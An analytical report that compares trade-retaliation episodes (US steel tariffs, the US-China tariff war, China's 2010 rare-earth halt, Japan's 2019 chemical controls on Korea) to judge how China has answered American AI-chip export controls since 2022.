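The ruling that the steel tariffs were illegal did little on its own to end them. The WTO panel had found against the United States by July 2003, but Bush appealed and kept the tariffs for almost five more months. Deseret News' *Bush yields to WTO, lifts tariffs on steel* (2003) reported that their illegality was only a minor consideration for him. It quoted a senior aide as saying that "defiance had real costs", which the aide listed as lost exports, lost credibility and another quarrel with Europe.

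The timing suggests that the threatened duties mattered more. Bush ended the tariffs six days before the WTO adopted the ruling. Adoption would have started the EU's five-day countdown to duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods. *In the End, Bush Was Pressed*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that his advisers had expected to have about 36 months before anyone could retaliate, by which time the tariffs would have expired and the 2004 election would be over. They had misjudged the trigger for retaliation, which the Commission had published 20 months earlier. The EU's targets included Florida citrus, Carolina textiles and Midwestern manufactured goods, all from places that Bush wanted to win or keep.

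Domestic politics had meanwhile made the tariffs less valuable to Bush. Hufbauer and Goodrich (2003), in *Next Move in Steel*, judged that steel users had probably lost more business and jobs than steelmakers had gained. The steelworkers' union had endorsed a Democrat for president. Steel-state members of Congress had already given Bush what he wanted by helping him win the authority to negotiate trade deals. But these pressures had built up gradually and don't explain why he lifted the tariffs in the first week of December.

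The Bush administration gave other reasons. Bush said the tariffs had achieved their purpose (RFE/RL, 2003), and his trade representative, Robert Zoellick, told The Washington Times (2003) that the decision was "independent" of politics. An administration that had given in to a threat would probably have said the same.

Bush most likely became willing to end the tariffs because of pressure from steel users, and ended them when he did because of the EU's list. The ruling made that list a serious threat, since without it the longer list could not have taken effect until March 2005, when the American tariffs were due to expire anyway. The ruling also made it harder for Bush to call the European duties illegal and answer them with more of his own. Robert Scott, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, thought that Bush should have gone "tit for tat" and that the Europeans would have backed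 down. That is possible, but the EU could have kept to its published plan with little political damage.

The EU dropped its threat as soon as the tariffs ended, according to Transport Topics' *Bush Lifts Tariffs on Foreign Steel*. This looks more like the spiral model than the deterrence model, since the EU answered a concession with one of its own and made no new demands. The protected industry made modest gains. Some failing steelmakers found new owners and reopened plants, while others were still bankrupt when the tariffs ended. Lamy said European steel exports to the United States fell by about 15%.

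### 2018–2020: retaliation without waiting for a ruling

President Donald Trump's metal tariffs of March 2018 resembled Bush's, but he justified them on national security grounds. The United States held that WTO judges therefore could not review them, and USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021) later argued this position in full. Other countries did not wait for a WTO ruling before responding. The European Commission treated the tariffs as safeguards despite the national security justification and again prepared a "substantially equivalent" response in two stages. Steel Market Update (2018) put the first stage at $3.34 billion of trade in June 2018 and the second at $4.22 billion in 2021. Canada, Mexico, Turkey, Russia and China also retaliated.

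Each side thought the other was breaking the rules. *The Repercussions of Section 232 Tariffs* (2018), a paper defending the American position, called the retaliation a clear violation of WTO rules. It also pointed out that the United States had taken its complaint to the WTO instead of striking back at the countries that retaliated over metals. The metals dispute stayed fairly well contained. In 2021 the EU suspended the second stage of its retaliation before it took effect, and later that year Washington replaced the tariffs on European metal with quotas.

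A separate dispute with China went differently. The Trump administration had concluded that China was pressuring American companies to hand over technology, and it set out to stop this. *The Return to Protectionism* (Fajgelbaum, Goldberg and colleagues, 2020) gives the value of the Chinese goods covered by the first three rounds of tariffs.

| Date | American tariff on Chinese goods | Chinese reply |
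|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | 25% on $34 billion | 25% on a similar value |
| August 2018 | 25% on $14 billion | 25% on a similar value |
| September 2018 | 10% on $199 billion | 5–10% on about $60 billion |
| May–June 2019 | September 2018 tariff raised to 25% | Many of the September 2018 tariffs raised, to as much as 25% |
| September 2019 | 15% on roughly $110 billion more | 5–10% on part of a $75 billion list |

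China matched the first two rounds of American tariffs almost exactly. It then fell behind because it was running out of imports to tax. It bought only about $130 billion of American goods a year and sold the United States about $500 billion. A government in that position has to raise rates on the same goods, give up, or find another kind of pressure.

Fajgelbaum and colleagues compared imports of a product from countries the tariffs hit with imports of the same product from elsewhere. Imports of the targeted goods fell by 31.7%, but imports of the same products from all countries fell by only 2.5%, so buyers mostly switched suppliers. Prices before duty didn't fall, so American buyers paid the whole tariff, at a cost of about $51 billion a year.

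Most of that money stayed in the country. The government collected about $34 billion in tariffs and American producers gained about $9 billion, leaving a net loss of about $7 billion, or 0.04% of GDP. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero loss. Without foreign retaliation, the same model gives a gain of $0.5 billion, so retaliation cost the United States roughly $8 billion a year. The data end in April 2019, so they miss the last two rounds, and they capture only short-run effects.

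These are small sums for an economy of that size, so the retaliating countries relied on where the losses fell. Fajgelbaum and colleagues found that American tariffs favoured industries in counties with close elections, while foreign retaliation fell heavily on farm goods. Workers in strongly Republican counties lost the most. A list aimed at the president's supporters had helped end a dispute in 2003, but this time the administration paid farmers more than $20 billion in compensation, which kept many of them on its side and allowed the dispute to continue.

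The United States and China stopped escalating when they signed the Phase One deal on 15 January 2020. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at its 2017 rate. The United States halved its latest tariff and left most of the others in place. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, calculated that China bought less than 60% of the total it had promised and none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, but the targets were also very ambitious.

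The deal's enforcement rules were designed to prevent spirals by limiting retaliation. If talks about a broken promise failed, the complaining side could impose a proportionate penalty. The other side could not retaliate if it thought the penalty was imposed in good faith, and if it thought otherwise, its only remedy was to leave the deal. The United States didn't use the procedure when China fell short, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

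### What kept replies in proportion

WTO rules helped contain the 2002 dispute by giving the EU an amount to match and a date to act, and by letting both governments see in advance what defiance would cost. They can't be the whole explanation, because China also matched the first American rounds in 2018 without a ruling that set the amount. Washington's response to China's retaliation set off the escalation. In June 2018, after China had announced that it would match the first round, Trump threatened tariffs on another $200 billion of goods and treated the Chinese response as proof that Beijing would not change. This is close to Jervis's spiral model.

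The same administration did not counter-retaliate over metals, most plausibly because the two sets of tariffs had different purposes. A tariff that protects steelmakers works whether or not Europe retaliates, but a tariff meant to change Chinese policy has failed if China retaliates without conceding, which tempts the government to try a larger one. By this reasoning, a chip control is less likely to escalate if officials only want to keep chips out of Chinese data centres than if they want Beijing to concede something. This explanation is uncertain, since Trump also had more to gain politically from a fight with China than from one with Canada.

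### Where the comparison with export controls fails

A laboratory that faces a 25% tariff on a $30,000 chip can still buy it for $37,500. If an export control bars the sale, the laboratory has to smuggle the chip, rent one abroad, or use a worse one. The buyers Fajgelbaum and colleagues studied could switch to suppliers in other countries because many countries make furniture and machine parts. China has no such alternative for the most advanced chips, so a control pushes it towards building its own.

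This also makes proportion harder to judge. The Commission could calculate a ceiling of €626 million because a tariff produces a sum of money. No comparable figure exists for a lithography machine that a Chinese chipmaker never receives, since its value depends on what the company would have made with it and what others would have built with the chips, so China can't work out an equivalent restriction on gallium even if it wants to. Each government will tend to count its own losses more fully than the other's, and may see the other's honest attempt at matching as an escalation.

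Retaliating states also choose different targets when they use export controls. In 1930 and 2002 they targeted goods they could do without, such as American cars and pinball machines, and the other side lost some sales. A mineral control works only if the other side needs the mineral. Few states control such a material, so fewer can retaliate this way than with tariffs, but those that can may stop a rival's factories within weeks. China's reply to the chip controls is therefore potentially far more disruptive than tariffs on T-shirts. It could also end a dispute faster if carmakers lobby Washington as steel users did in 2003.

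Ending an export control doesn't reverse its effects as completely as ending a tariff does. European steel exporters could return to the American market in December 2003 and find their customers much as before. A Chinese company that has spent several years adapting its software to Huawei's chips may not go back to Nvidia when the controls end, and its government may not want it to.

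## Rare earths in 2010 and chip chemicals in 2019: two export disputes that ended

Countries restricted exports that other countries' factories needed before the current dispute between China and the United States. In 2010 China held back rare earths from Japan during a quarrel over a fishing boat, and in 2019 Japan made it harder for South Korea to buy three chemicals used in chipmaking. Neither dispute became a retaliation spiral, although the Korean one spread to military intelligence sharing. Researchers have also measured how industries in the restricted countries responded, so these cases offer better evidence than the tariff wars on whether export controls speed up development in the industries they hit.

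### The fishing boat and the missing shipments

China had been rationing rare-earth exports for years before its dispute with Japan. According to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025), the government cut its export quota by around 12% a year from 2005 to 2009, then in July 2010 cut the quota for the rest of the year by 72%. It cited illegal mining and pollution. China then produced about 97% of the world's basic rare-earth oxides, so manufacturers everywhere had reason to worry.

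On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near the Senkaku islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan arrested the captain and on 19 September extended his detention. Two days later, traders found they couldn't get rare earths out of Chinese ports. One told the Associated Press that only shipments to Japan had stopped (Yuasa 2010, *Traders*). Japan bought about half of China's rare-earth exports, though its manufacturers probably had several months of stock.

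Japan released the captain on 24 September. China then demanded an apology and compensation, which Japan refused. Chinese customs offices let some shipments through within days, but delays continued for about two months. For ten days in October, the delays also affected shipments to Europe and the United States. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, dates the full recovery to 29 November. Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, gives 20 November.

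The captain went home three days after the shipments stopped, but it is hard to say how much the halt contributed to his release, because China had also suspended ministerial contacts, discouraged tourism and detained four Japanese nationals. The halt didn't win China the islands, and in 2012 the Japanese government bought three of them from their private owner, which set off a larger dispute.

### Was there an embargo?

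China never announced a ban, and Premier Wen Jiabao said in October 2010 that it had not obstructed the trade and would not. An analyst quoted in *China denies rare earth ban on Japan* (2010) blamed the export quotas, which the government had issued long before the collision. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi, 2018) cites one scholar who found Japan's import figures inconsistent with an embargo and another who noted that rare earths were already a grievance between the two countries.

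Japan's trade ministry surveyed companies that autumn. All 31 respondents that traded in rare earths reported trouble importing them. About a third said that Chinese customs had refused their export licences, and 45% said that goods had got stuck in the customs area. Vekasi notes that the companies had some reason to exaggerate, since they wanted their government's help.

The quotas alone can't easily explain the timing. Wang, Cook and Teixeira, in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, note that traders did not expect exporters to use up their quotas before late October, and that producers with plenty of quota left had also stopped shipping. They think the import figures are too coarse to settle the matter, because monthly totals mix cheap rare earths with expensive ones and a price jump can hide a fall in tonnage. China's commerce minister, Chen Deming, said on television that companies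 might have held back shipments out of patriotism, which suggests that some shipments were held back.

Shipments to Japan very probably stopped because of the arrest. It is less clear who gave the order, although Japanese officials later told researchers they had understood it to come from the central government.

This uncertainty could have been dangerous. An undeclared embargo is close to the misread move in the tit-for-tat games, because the victim can't be sure that anyone defected, and the other side can deny it. If Japan had retaliated by banning exports of, say, machine parts, Beijing might have seen the ban as an unprovoked attack. Japan instead spent money on reducing its dependence on China, which made sense whether or not China had ordered an embargo.

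### How Japan reduced its dependence

On 1 October 2010, ten days after the halt began, Japan's trade ministry invited proposals for reducing the use of Chinese rare earths. It offered about 42 billion yen ($513 million), and 160 projects qualified. Of these, 65 aimed to use less of the metals or replace them, 62 to recycle them, and only seven to find new supplies. Japanese diplomats looked for mines from Kazakhstan to Vietnam, and a state agency helped rescue the Australian miner Lynas from collapse.

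China supplied more than 90% of Japan's rare-earth imports before the dispute. Vekasi found that its share was around 60% by weight by early 2018, and Quartz gives 58% within a decade. Japan probably depended on China more than either figure suggests, since much of what it bought from Vietnam was mined in China. Seaman (2012) attributes part of the early drop in imports to lower demand after an economic slump and the 2011 earthquake.

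Vekasi tried to separate the effect of the embargo from that of the quotas and prices, which changed in the same year. She tracked how widely Japan and the United States spread their purchases each month from 2005 to 2014, using an index that runs from 0 for a single supplier towards 1 for many. Japan's index rose significantly after September 2010, even allowing for prices and quotas. The quotas had no significant effect once she included the embargo. She found no such shift in the United States, which faced the same quotas but wasn't the embargo's target.

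So Japan seems to have responded more to the threat than to the scarcity. Her first measure of the embargo treats it as starting in 2010 and never ending, so it could also pick up anything else that changed for Japan around then. She also tried Google searches for rare earths, which jumped at the time of the embargo and then faded. The result for Japan was the same. The contrast with the United States is weaker evidence, because Japan used far more rare earths and might have diversified sooner anyway.

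New mining added supply slowly. Lynas started producing rare-earth oxides in Malaysia only in 2013. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened, closed when its owner went bankrupt, and started again in 2018 with a Chinese company as a minority shareholder. Some companies with stockpiles refused to sell because they feared running out. Most of the quick adjustment therefore came from the companies that used rare earths.

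### Inventions outside China

Alfaro and colleagues measured that adjustment across the 50 largest economies. Rare-earth prices had risen by a factor of 10 to 45, depending on the element. Such increases might encourage invention because they raise the savings from using less metal. If a motor contains $20 worth of magnet metal, a redesign that halves the metal saves $10 a motor. If the price rises tenfold, the same redesign saves $100, so engineering work that wasn't worth paying for in 2009 can become worthwhile. The incentive is strongest when manufacturers can't simply use another material in their existing designs.

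The researchers scored each manufacturing industry by how much rare earth it used, directly and through suppliers, and how hard the elements were to replace. They collected about 30,000 rare-earth patents and used a language model to identify inventions that used less of the elements or none. They compared highly exposed industries with less exposed ones, before and after 2010.

Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average produced 7.4% more of these patents after the shock. In China, where manufacturers still had plenty of rare earths, there was no clear change. One Korean company, Daesung Electric, filed a patent for a position sensor without rare-earth magnets and gave the recent price rise as a reason.

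Annual export growth also rose in the more exposed industries outside China relative to the others, by 0.35 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. The effect was clearest in Japan and weakest in the United States, where it was indistinguishable from zero. The policy may therefore have helped some of the foreign manufacturers it put at a disadvantage.

The timing supports the idea that the restrictions caused the inventions. The two groups of industries had followed similar paths until 2010, and the burst of patents faded after 2015, once China had relaxed its limits. The growth of electric cars and wind turbines, which use a lot of rare earths, could also explain the burst. Alfaro and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for each industry's total patenting, subsidies and foreign demand, but no set of controls can fully rule it out.

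Their comparison measures exposed industries only against others in the same country, so it also can't show that the restrictions made any country richer. To estimate the overall effect, they used a model of world trade. In the model, if technology is fixed, China gains a great deal and other countries lose a great deal. When companies can redirect their research, the other countries' losses nearly disappear and China keeps only a modest gain.

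AI chips meet the main conditions of this argument, since AI developers spend heavily on them and can't easily do without them. By the same logic, a chip control should encourage Chinese developers to find ways of using less compute. But China's quotas mostly raised prices, as a tariff does, while a chip control bars the sale. Those who innovated in response to the quotas also included the world's leading car and electronics companies, which had far more experience in their fields than Chinese chipmakers have in making advanced chips.

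### The ruling on China's quotas

In March 2012, the United States, the European Union and Japan asked for consultations in WTO cases DS431 to DS433, which challenged China's quotas and export duties. These measures affected all foreign buyers. The September 2010 halt played no part in the rulings. According to USTR's *Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum*, China defended the quotas as a way to conserve an exhaustible resource and the duties as a way to protect the environment.

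A panel rejected both defences in March 2014. It concluded that the quotas were meant to serve China's industrial policy by favouring Chinese manufacturers. The Appellate Body upheld the result in August, and the parties agreed that China would comply by 2 May 2015. China ended its quotas and export duties that year.

The case took 29 months from the first request to the adoption of the ruling, compared with 21 months for the American steel case. Prices had peaked in 2011, before the case began. Beattie (2015), in *Rare earths and China's self-correcting folly*, gave the market at least as much credit as the judges, and noted that Chinese companies had undermined the quotas with the same tricks they used to get around other countries' trade barriers. Alfaro and colleagues think prices fell over the following years more because China relaxed its limits than because of new foreign mines, and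 that lower demand also helped somewhat.

I find it most likely that the ruling made China drop a policy that was already losing its value.

By 2012, Chinese exporters were no longer using their full quotas, so China lost little by ending them. China also kept the means to restrict exports again. It replaced the quotas with export licences and the export duties with a resource tax, which Chinese buyers pay too. Yang, a political scientist in Taiwan, argues that state control of the industry tightened after 2010, partly in response to Japan's efforts to escape it.

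### Three chemicals and a court order

In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War, when Korea was a Japanese colony. Japan held that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. On 1 July 2019 it announced that, from 4 July, Japanese exporters would need a separate licence for each contract to sell three materials to a South Korean buyer. The materials were photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits; hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon; and fluorinated polyimide, a film used in displays.

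The Japanese government denied that this was retaliation. According to the South China Morning Post, its chief spokesman, Yoshihide Suga, cited national security and a loss of "mutual trust", but also complained that Seoul had not satisfactorily resolved the forced-labour issue. The South Koreans had good grounds for seeing a link, because a rule meant only to keep chemicals out of the wrong hands wouldn't depend on a wartime compensation claim.

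| Date | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Requires individual licences for the three materials | Protests at the WTO, while consumers boycott Japanese goods |
| August 2019 | Removes South Korea from its list of trusted buyers | Says it will remove Japan from its own list and end an intelligence-sharing pact |
| September 2019 | Keeps the licensing rules | Files a WTO complaint |
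| November 2019 | Agrees to talks on export controls | Keeps the pact hours before it would have expired, and suspends the complaint |
| June 2020 | Still keeps the rules | Revives the complaint |
| March 2023 | Lifts the rules on the three materials | Withdraws the complaint and fully restores the pact |

South Korea matched Japan's move by removing Japan from its own trusted list, but ending their intelligence-sharing pact would have extended the dispute from trade to security. The two countries used the pact to share information about North Korean missiles, and the United States relied on their cooperation. Seoul had little hope of hurting Japan through trade in the same way, but threatening the pact could make Washington care about the dispute. American officials pressed Seoul hard to keep the pact, and it did.

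Japan and South Korea failed at compartmentalisation, the practice of keeping one dispute from spilling over into others. Japan let a court case affect trade, and South Korea then let trade affect defence. The dispute stopped growing partly because both countries depended on an ally that wanted it to stop, whereas China and the United States have no such ally in common.

### What South Korean chipmakers did

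South Korea bought more than nine-tenths of its photoresist and fluorinated polyimide from Japan, but less than half of its hydrogen fluoride. *Semiconductor Raw Material Import Critical For South Korean Industry* (Zafar) gives the trade association figure for photoresist in 2019 as 91.9%. Yet hydrogen fluoride was the material whose supply was disrupted. Japan's exports of it to South Korea fell by 83.7% in volume between June and July 2019, The Japan Times (2019) reported.

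One month's figures could reflect stockpiling before the rules took effect. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) compared exports of each material to South Korea with exports of the same material to other countries and of other products to South Korea. It confirmed a large fall in hydrogen fluoride exports but found none in the other two materials. The controls on those two were therefore mostly a threat, and Japan had begun approving photoresist shipments within weeks.

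South Korea's government reacted to the threat as well as to the shortage. In August 2019 it promised about 7.8 trillion won ($6.5 billion) over seven years for research on materials, parts and equipment. Local companies such as Soulbrain and SK Materials increased their production of high-purity hydrogen fluoride. Chipmakers had been slow to use local suppliers because testing a new chemical takes months and a bad batch can ruin many chips, but the dispute gave them a reason to take that risk.

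Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from roughly 42% in 2018 to under 10% in 2022, while its share of photoresist imports fell from over 90% to a little under 80%. The shift away from Japanese photoresist suppliers was even smaller than those figures suggest, since some of the new photoresist came from a Belgian plant partly owned by a Japanese company. Kim (2024) also found that Korean producers responded differently for each material. Blue Roof Politics' *Two Years After Japan's Trade War, South Korea's Material Industry is Thriving* claimed that local companies "easily replaced" the Japanese imports, which is true of hydrogen fluoride at most.

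No major chip factory stopped for lack of chemicals. South Korea's chip exports fell by about a quarter in 2019, but memory prices had been dropping since the previous year. Japan's hydrogen fluoride makers were the clearest losers, because their customers had found other suppliers by the time the rules ended.

### Why the settlement came from leaders

A WTO ruling was unlikely to end the Korean dispute. Japan could rely on the security exception, which lets a state break its trade commitments to protect essential security interests. CISTEC (2019), a Japanese export-control centre, argued that the exception covered the new rules. Japan might still have lost, because a WTO panel had decided in April 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, that judges could review such claims. But from December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few judges to hear appeals, because the United States had blocked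 new appointments, so Japan could have left the case unresolved by appealing against a defeat. The WTO agreed to set up a panel in July 2020, but the panel never issued a ruling.

Even a win at the WTO would have helped South Korea only with the licences, because WTO judges can't decide who owes compensation for forced labour. They also rarely make the loser pay for past harm, so a government that expects to lose can still gain several years of advantage. China, for example, owed nothing for the years in which its quotas had kept rare earths from foreign factories.

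President Yoon Suk-yeol took office in 2022 wanting better relations with Japan. On 6 March 2023 his government proposed that a South Korean foundation pay the forced-labour victims, using donations from South Korean companies. Ten days later he met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo, and Japan agreed to lift its rules on the three materials. Each country put the other back on its trusted list within months.

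Yoon's plan was unpopular at home, and some of the victims refused the money. A president who didn't want a settlement would hardly have accepted that opposition, so the plan was a credible signal that Yoon did. Kishida gave up much less. Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, had attacked the plan in opposition but kept it after taking office.

A leaders' meeting may have helped end the dispute in 2010 too. Prime Minister Naoto Kan met President Hu Jintao in Yokohama on 13 November, and rare-earth shipments to Japan returned to normal within about two weeks. Neither government publicly linked the two events.

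Such meetings can restore trade quickly, but they leave each government free to restrict it again. In January 2026, during a new dispute, China banned exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses. Japan's rare-earth imports from China fell 57% that month, Marine Link reported, although Japanese officials warned against reading much into one month's data. After fifteen years of subsidies and new suppliers, Japan depended less on Chinese rare earths than it had in 2010, but it still needed them.

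## American chip controls and China's replies, 2022–2024

Japan's 2019 rules made South Korea wait for three chemicals. The controls the United States imposed on China on 7 October 2022 were harsher, and aimed to hold China's ability to buy and make advanced chips at a fixed level. The United States tightened them in October 2023 and again in December 2024. China's early replies were slow and fairly mild, but by the end of 2024 it was replying within a day.

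### What the rules of October 2022 covered

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces American export controls. Its October 2022 rules stopped Chinese customers from buying the best AI chips and Chinese factories from buying the equipment to make their own.

A chip needed a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse, if it reached both of two limits. The first was a score of 4,800 for processing power. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes this score as the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers therefore scores 4,800. The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Developers train large models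 on thousands of chips that constantly share results, so slow connections make a chip less useful for training even if it calculates quickly. Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its leading AI chips, reached both limits.

For factories, the limits depended on the product. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), suppliers needed a licence to ship to a Chinese plant that made any of the following:

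- processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better
- working memory at 18 nanometres or less
- flash storage with 128 or more layers

The bureau would normally refuse a licence if a Chinese company owned the plant, and would decide case by case if a foreign company did. Americans also needed a licence to help advanced Chinese plants. The bureau said the changes were "targeted" and meant to keep chips out of Chinese weapons programmes, military planning and surveillance.

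The Biden administration's chip controls left most chips unrestricted, but *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as a sharp break with 25 years of policy. Earlier controls had mostly depended on whether the buyer was military, whereas these applied to the whole country. Earlier administrations had also raised the limits on what China could buy every few years, so that it could advance while staying behind, but the Biden administration meant to keep them where they were.

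A fixed performance limit becomes much more restrictive over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled about every 1.4 years. At that pace, today's best chip will have one-eighth the performance of the best chip available a little over four years from now.

### Japan and the Netherlands join

American controls on chipmaking machines would have achieved much less if Dutch and Japanese companies had taken over the sales. The Dutch government already kept ASML from selling its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. In March 2023 the Netherlands and Japan both announced controls on further types of advanced equipment. Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in TIME's *China Is Striking Back in the Tech War With the U.S* (2023) that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan together had roughly 90% of the world market for chip factory equipment.

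ITIF, a think tank that favours selling more chips to China, still supported the controls on chipmaking equipment. Its report *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* credits the Biden administration with bringing the two allies along, since it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Chinese chipmakers cannot quickly replace a missing machine, whereas AI developers can make do with weaker chips.

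China tried to talk both governments out of it and failed. "This will not be without consequences," a Chinese ambassador warned in March 2023.

### China's slow first replies

China's first formal reply came on 12 December 2022, when it requested WTO consultations with the United States (case DS615). Chinese officials also reportedly considered subsidies of more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) for the chip industry, but Bloomberg reported in January 2023 that the plan was on hold. CSIS judged China's replies in those first months far from equivalent to the American measures.

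CSIS says one reason is that China had begun responding four years earlier. In April 2018 the United States barred ZTE, a large Chinese telecoms company, from buying American chips for breaking a settlement over illegal sales to Iran. ZTE stopped production and faced bankruptcy until President Trump stepped in at President Xi Jinping's request. China then added $35 billion to its national chip fund, and its companies began stockpiling chips and equipment. In 2020 Xi called for making foreign supply chains more dependent on China to deter others from cutting it off. A senior American official told CSIS that on a scale of one to ten, China's drive to remove American technology was "already an eleven" before October 2022.

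If this is right, the 2022 rules provoked China less than they seemed to, because its leaders had already stopped trusting American suppliers. In the race models, a control that adds little to a rival's enmity reduces the leader's safety only a little. But the official had an interest in making this argument, and wanting to make one's own chips isn't the same as being afraid of losing a race to superintelligence. Even on this argument, an earlier American control, the one on ZTE, made China's search for self-sufficiency more urgent, though China had announced that goal in 2015.

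In 2023 China moved from complaints to action. In March its cyberspace regulator opened a review of Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, and in May it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. Micron sold about $3.3 billion of goods a year in China, but the ban covered only some of its customers. China's antitrust authority also held up mergers involving American chip companies, including Intel's $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli manufacturer Tower Semiconductor, which Intel abandoned in August.

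On 3 July China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. The Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation, called this a tit-for-tat response to the American, Japanese and Dutch controls, and noted that licensing raised costs and the risk of refusal but did not stop exports. Allen thought it was a warning. Several chip companies said they expected no material effect, and other countries could recover both metals as by-products of aluminium and zinc production.

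As with the rare-earth halt of 2010, China gave reasons other than retaliation, citing cybersecurity for the Micron decision and national security for the mineral licences. According to Allen, Chinese diplomats privately admitted that the Micron ban was retaliation. Chen Fengying, a scholar at a Chinese state think tank, was more open about gallium. In China Policy's *strategic goods trade tightens*, she asks why a country that supplies the raw materials should accept a ban on buying the finished goods. The official reasons let China back down without losing face, but they also left Washington to guess what would end the restrictions.

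### October 2023: a better limit and a faster reply

Nvidia had designed two chips for China, the A800 and the H800. They were nearly identical to the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which put them below the second limit. Nvidia could sell them legally, so Chinese developers could buy almost the same processing power as before.

The bureau closed this gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange test, so a high enough processing score was enough to restrict a chip. It also added a test of performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that, as of January 2025, a chip scoring at least 1,600 faced the strictest controls if its density was at least 5.92.

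For example, a chip that scores 2,400 is under the main limit of 4,800. If it measures 400 square millimetres, its density is 6 and the strict controls apply. If its maker spreads the same computing power over 600 square millimetres, the density is 4 and the chip falls into a less restricted category. Without this test, a company could sell small, efficient chips that each scored under 4,800, and customers could link several of them to replace a banned one.

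In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that companies headquartered in China would need licences to buy restricted chips anywhere in the world. It also extended licensing requirements to more than 40 other countries through which chips might reach China.

Three days later, China announced export licensing for graphite, which is used in electric-car batteries. The timing suggests a reply, but the European Union had opened an inquiry into Chinese subsidies for electric cars two weeks earlier, so the United States may not have been the only target. In December 2023 China also told government bodies to buy computers whose processors and operating systems had passed a "security and reliability" review. Foreign businesses saw this as a barrier to Intel and AMD, according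 to WilmerHale's *China Imposes Series of Measures to Counter US Export Restrictions* (2024), a law firm's briefing. In August 2024 China extended its mineral licensing to antimony, a metal used in munitions.

### December 2024: a ban in reply

The third round came on 2 December 2024, seven weeks before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. The bureau also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor, and added 140 organisations to its Entity List, whose members need licences to receive American goods.

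The rules could cover even a machine made outside the United States, if it contained any American chip and its seller knew that it was going to certain Chinese factories. Japan and the Netherlands were exempt because they had comparable controls, which gave other countries a reason to adopt their own.

China replied the next day. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), translated by CSET, prohibited sales of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. "In principle", it also banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to anyone in the United States. Graphite exporters faced stricter checks on who would use their product and why.

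Anyone anywhere who passed the banned materials on to an American buyer would also break Chinese law. At the WTO in 2022, China had accused the United States of infringing other members' sovereignty by imposing its controls on their companies. China now claimed similar but narrower authority over foreign traders, covering goods that came from China but not foreign goods made with Chinese technology.

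China's order of 3 December was ready within a day, so it must have been in preparation for some time. New regulations on dual-use exports, which took effect on 1 December, had given the commerce ministry a single legal basis for such measures (Morrison Foerster, *China's New Export Control Framework*). Also on 3 December, four Chinese industry associations urged their members to be careful about buying American chips. Days later, China's antitrust regulator said it would reopen its approval of Nvidia's 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox, because Nvidia had promised to keep supplying Chinese customers. Nvidia couldn't keep that promise without breaking American law.

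WilmerHale thought China was partly trying to deter the incoming Trump administration from adding more restrictions, but China did not succeed. The ban stayed in force until the truce, when China suspended it. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that China extended the suspension on 24 November 2026.

### Did the replies match the controls?

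The dates of the mineral measures come from Global Trade Alert (2024).

| Move by the United States or its allies | China's main reply | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: first rules on chips and equipment | December 2022: WTO complaint | Two months |
| March 2023: Japanese and Dutch equipment controls | May 2023: partial ban on Micron; July 2023: gallium and germanium licences | Two to four months |
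| October 2023: tighter chip limits | October 2023: graphite licences | Three days |
| No large new round | August 2024: antimony licences | – |
| December 2024: memory, equipment and 140 organisations | December 2024: mineral ban for the United States | One day |

China's replies grew and came much faster, but none before 2025 affected an American industry as much as the 2022 American rules affected Chinese chipmakers. According to CSIS, those rules set back several leading Chinese chip companies by years. Allen argued that Washington had "escalation dominance", because China could hurt the United States only by hurting itself more. China had also learned from Japan's response in 2010 that customers look for other suppliers when it cuts them off. The United States reacted similarly in January 2025, when it launched an initiative to secure critical minerals.

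China also held back because it wanted to keep Germany and South Korea from joining the controls, and a severe shortage might have pushed them towards Washington. Its 2023 licensing rules applied to buyers everywhere, while the harsher 2024 ban applied only to the United States. Allen's confidence looks less justified after the 2025 rare-earth licensing rules, which covered materials that other countries found much harder to replace.

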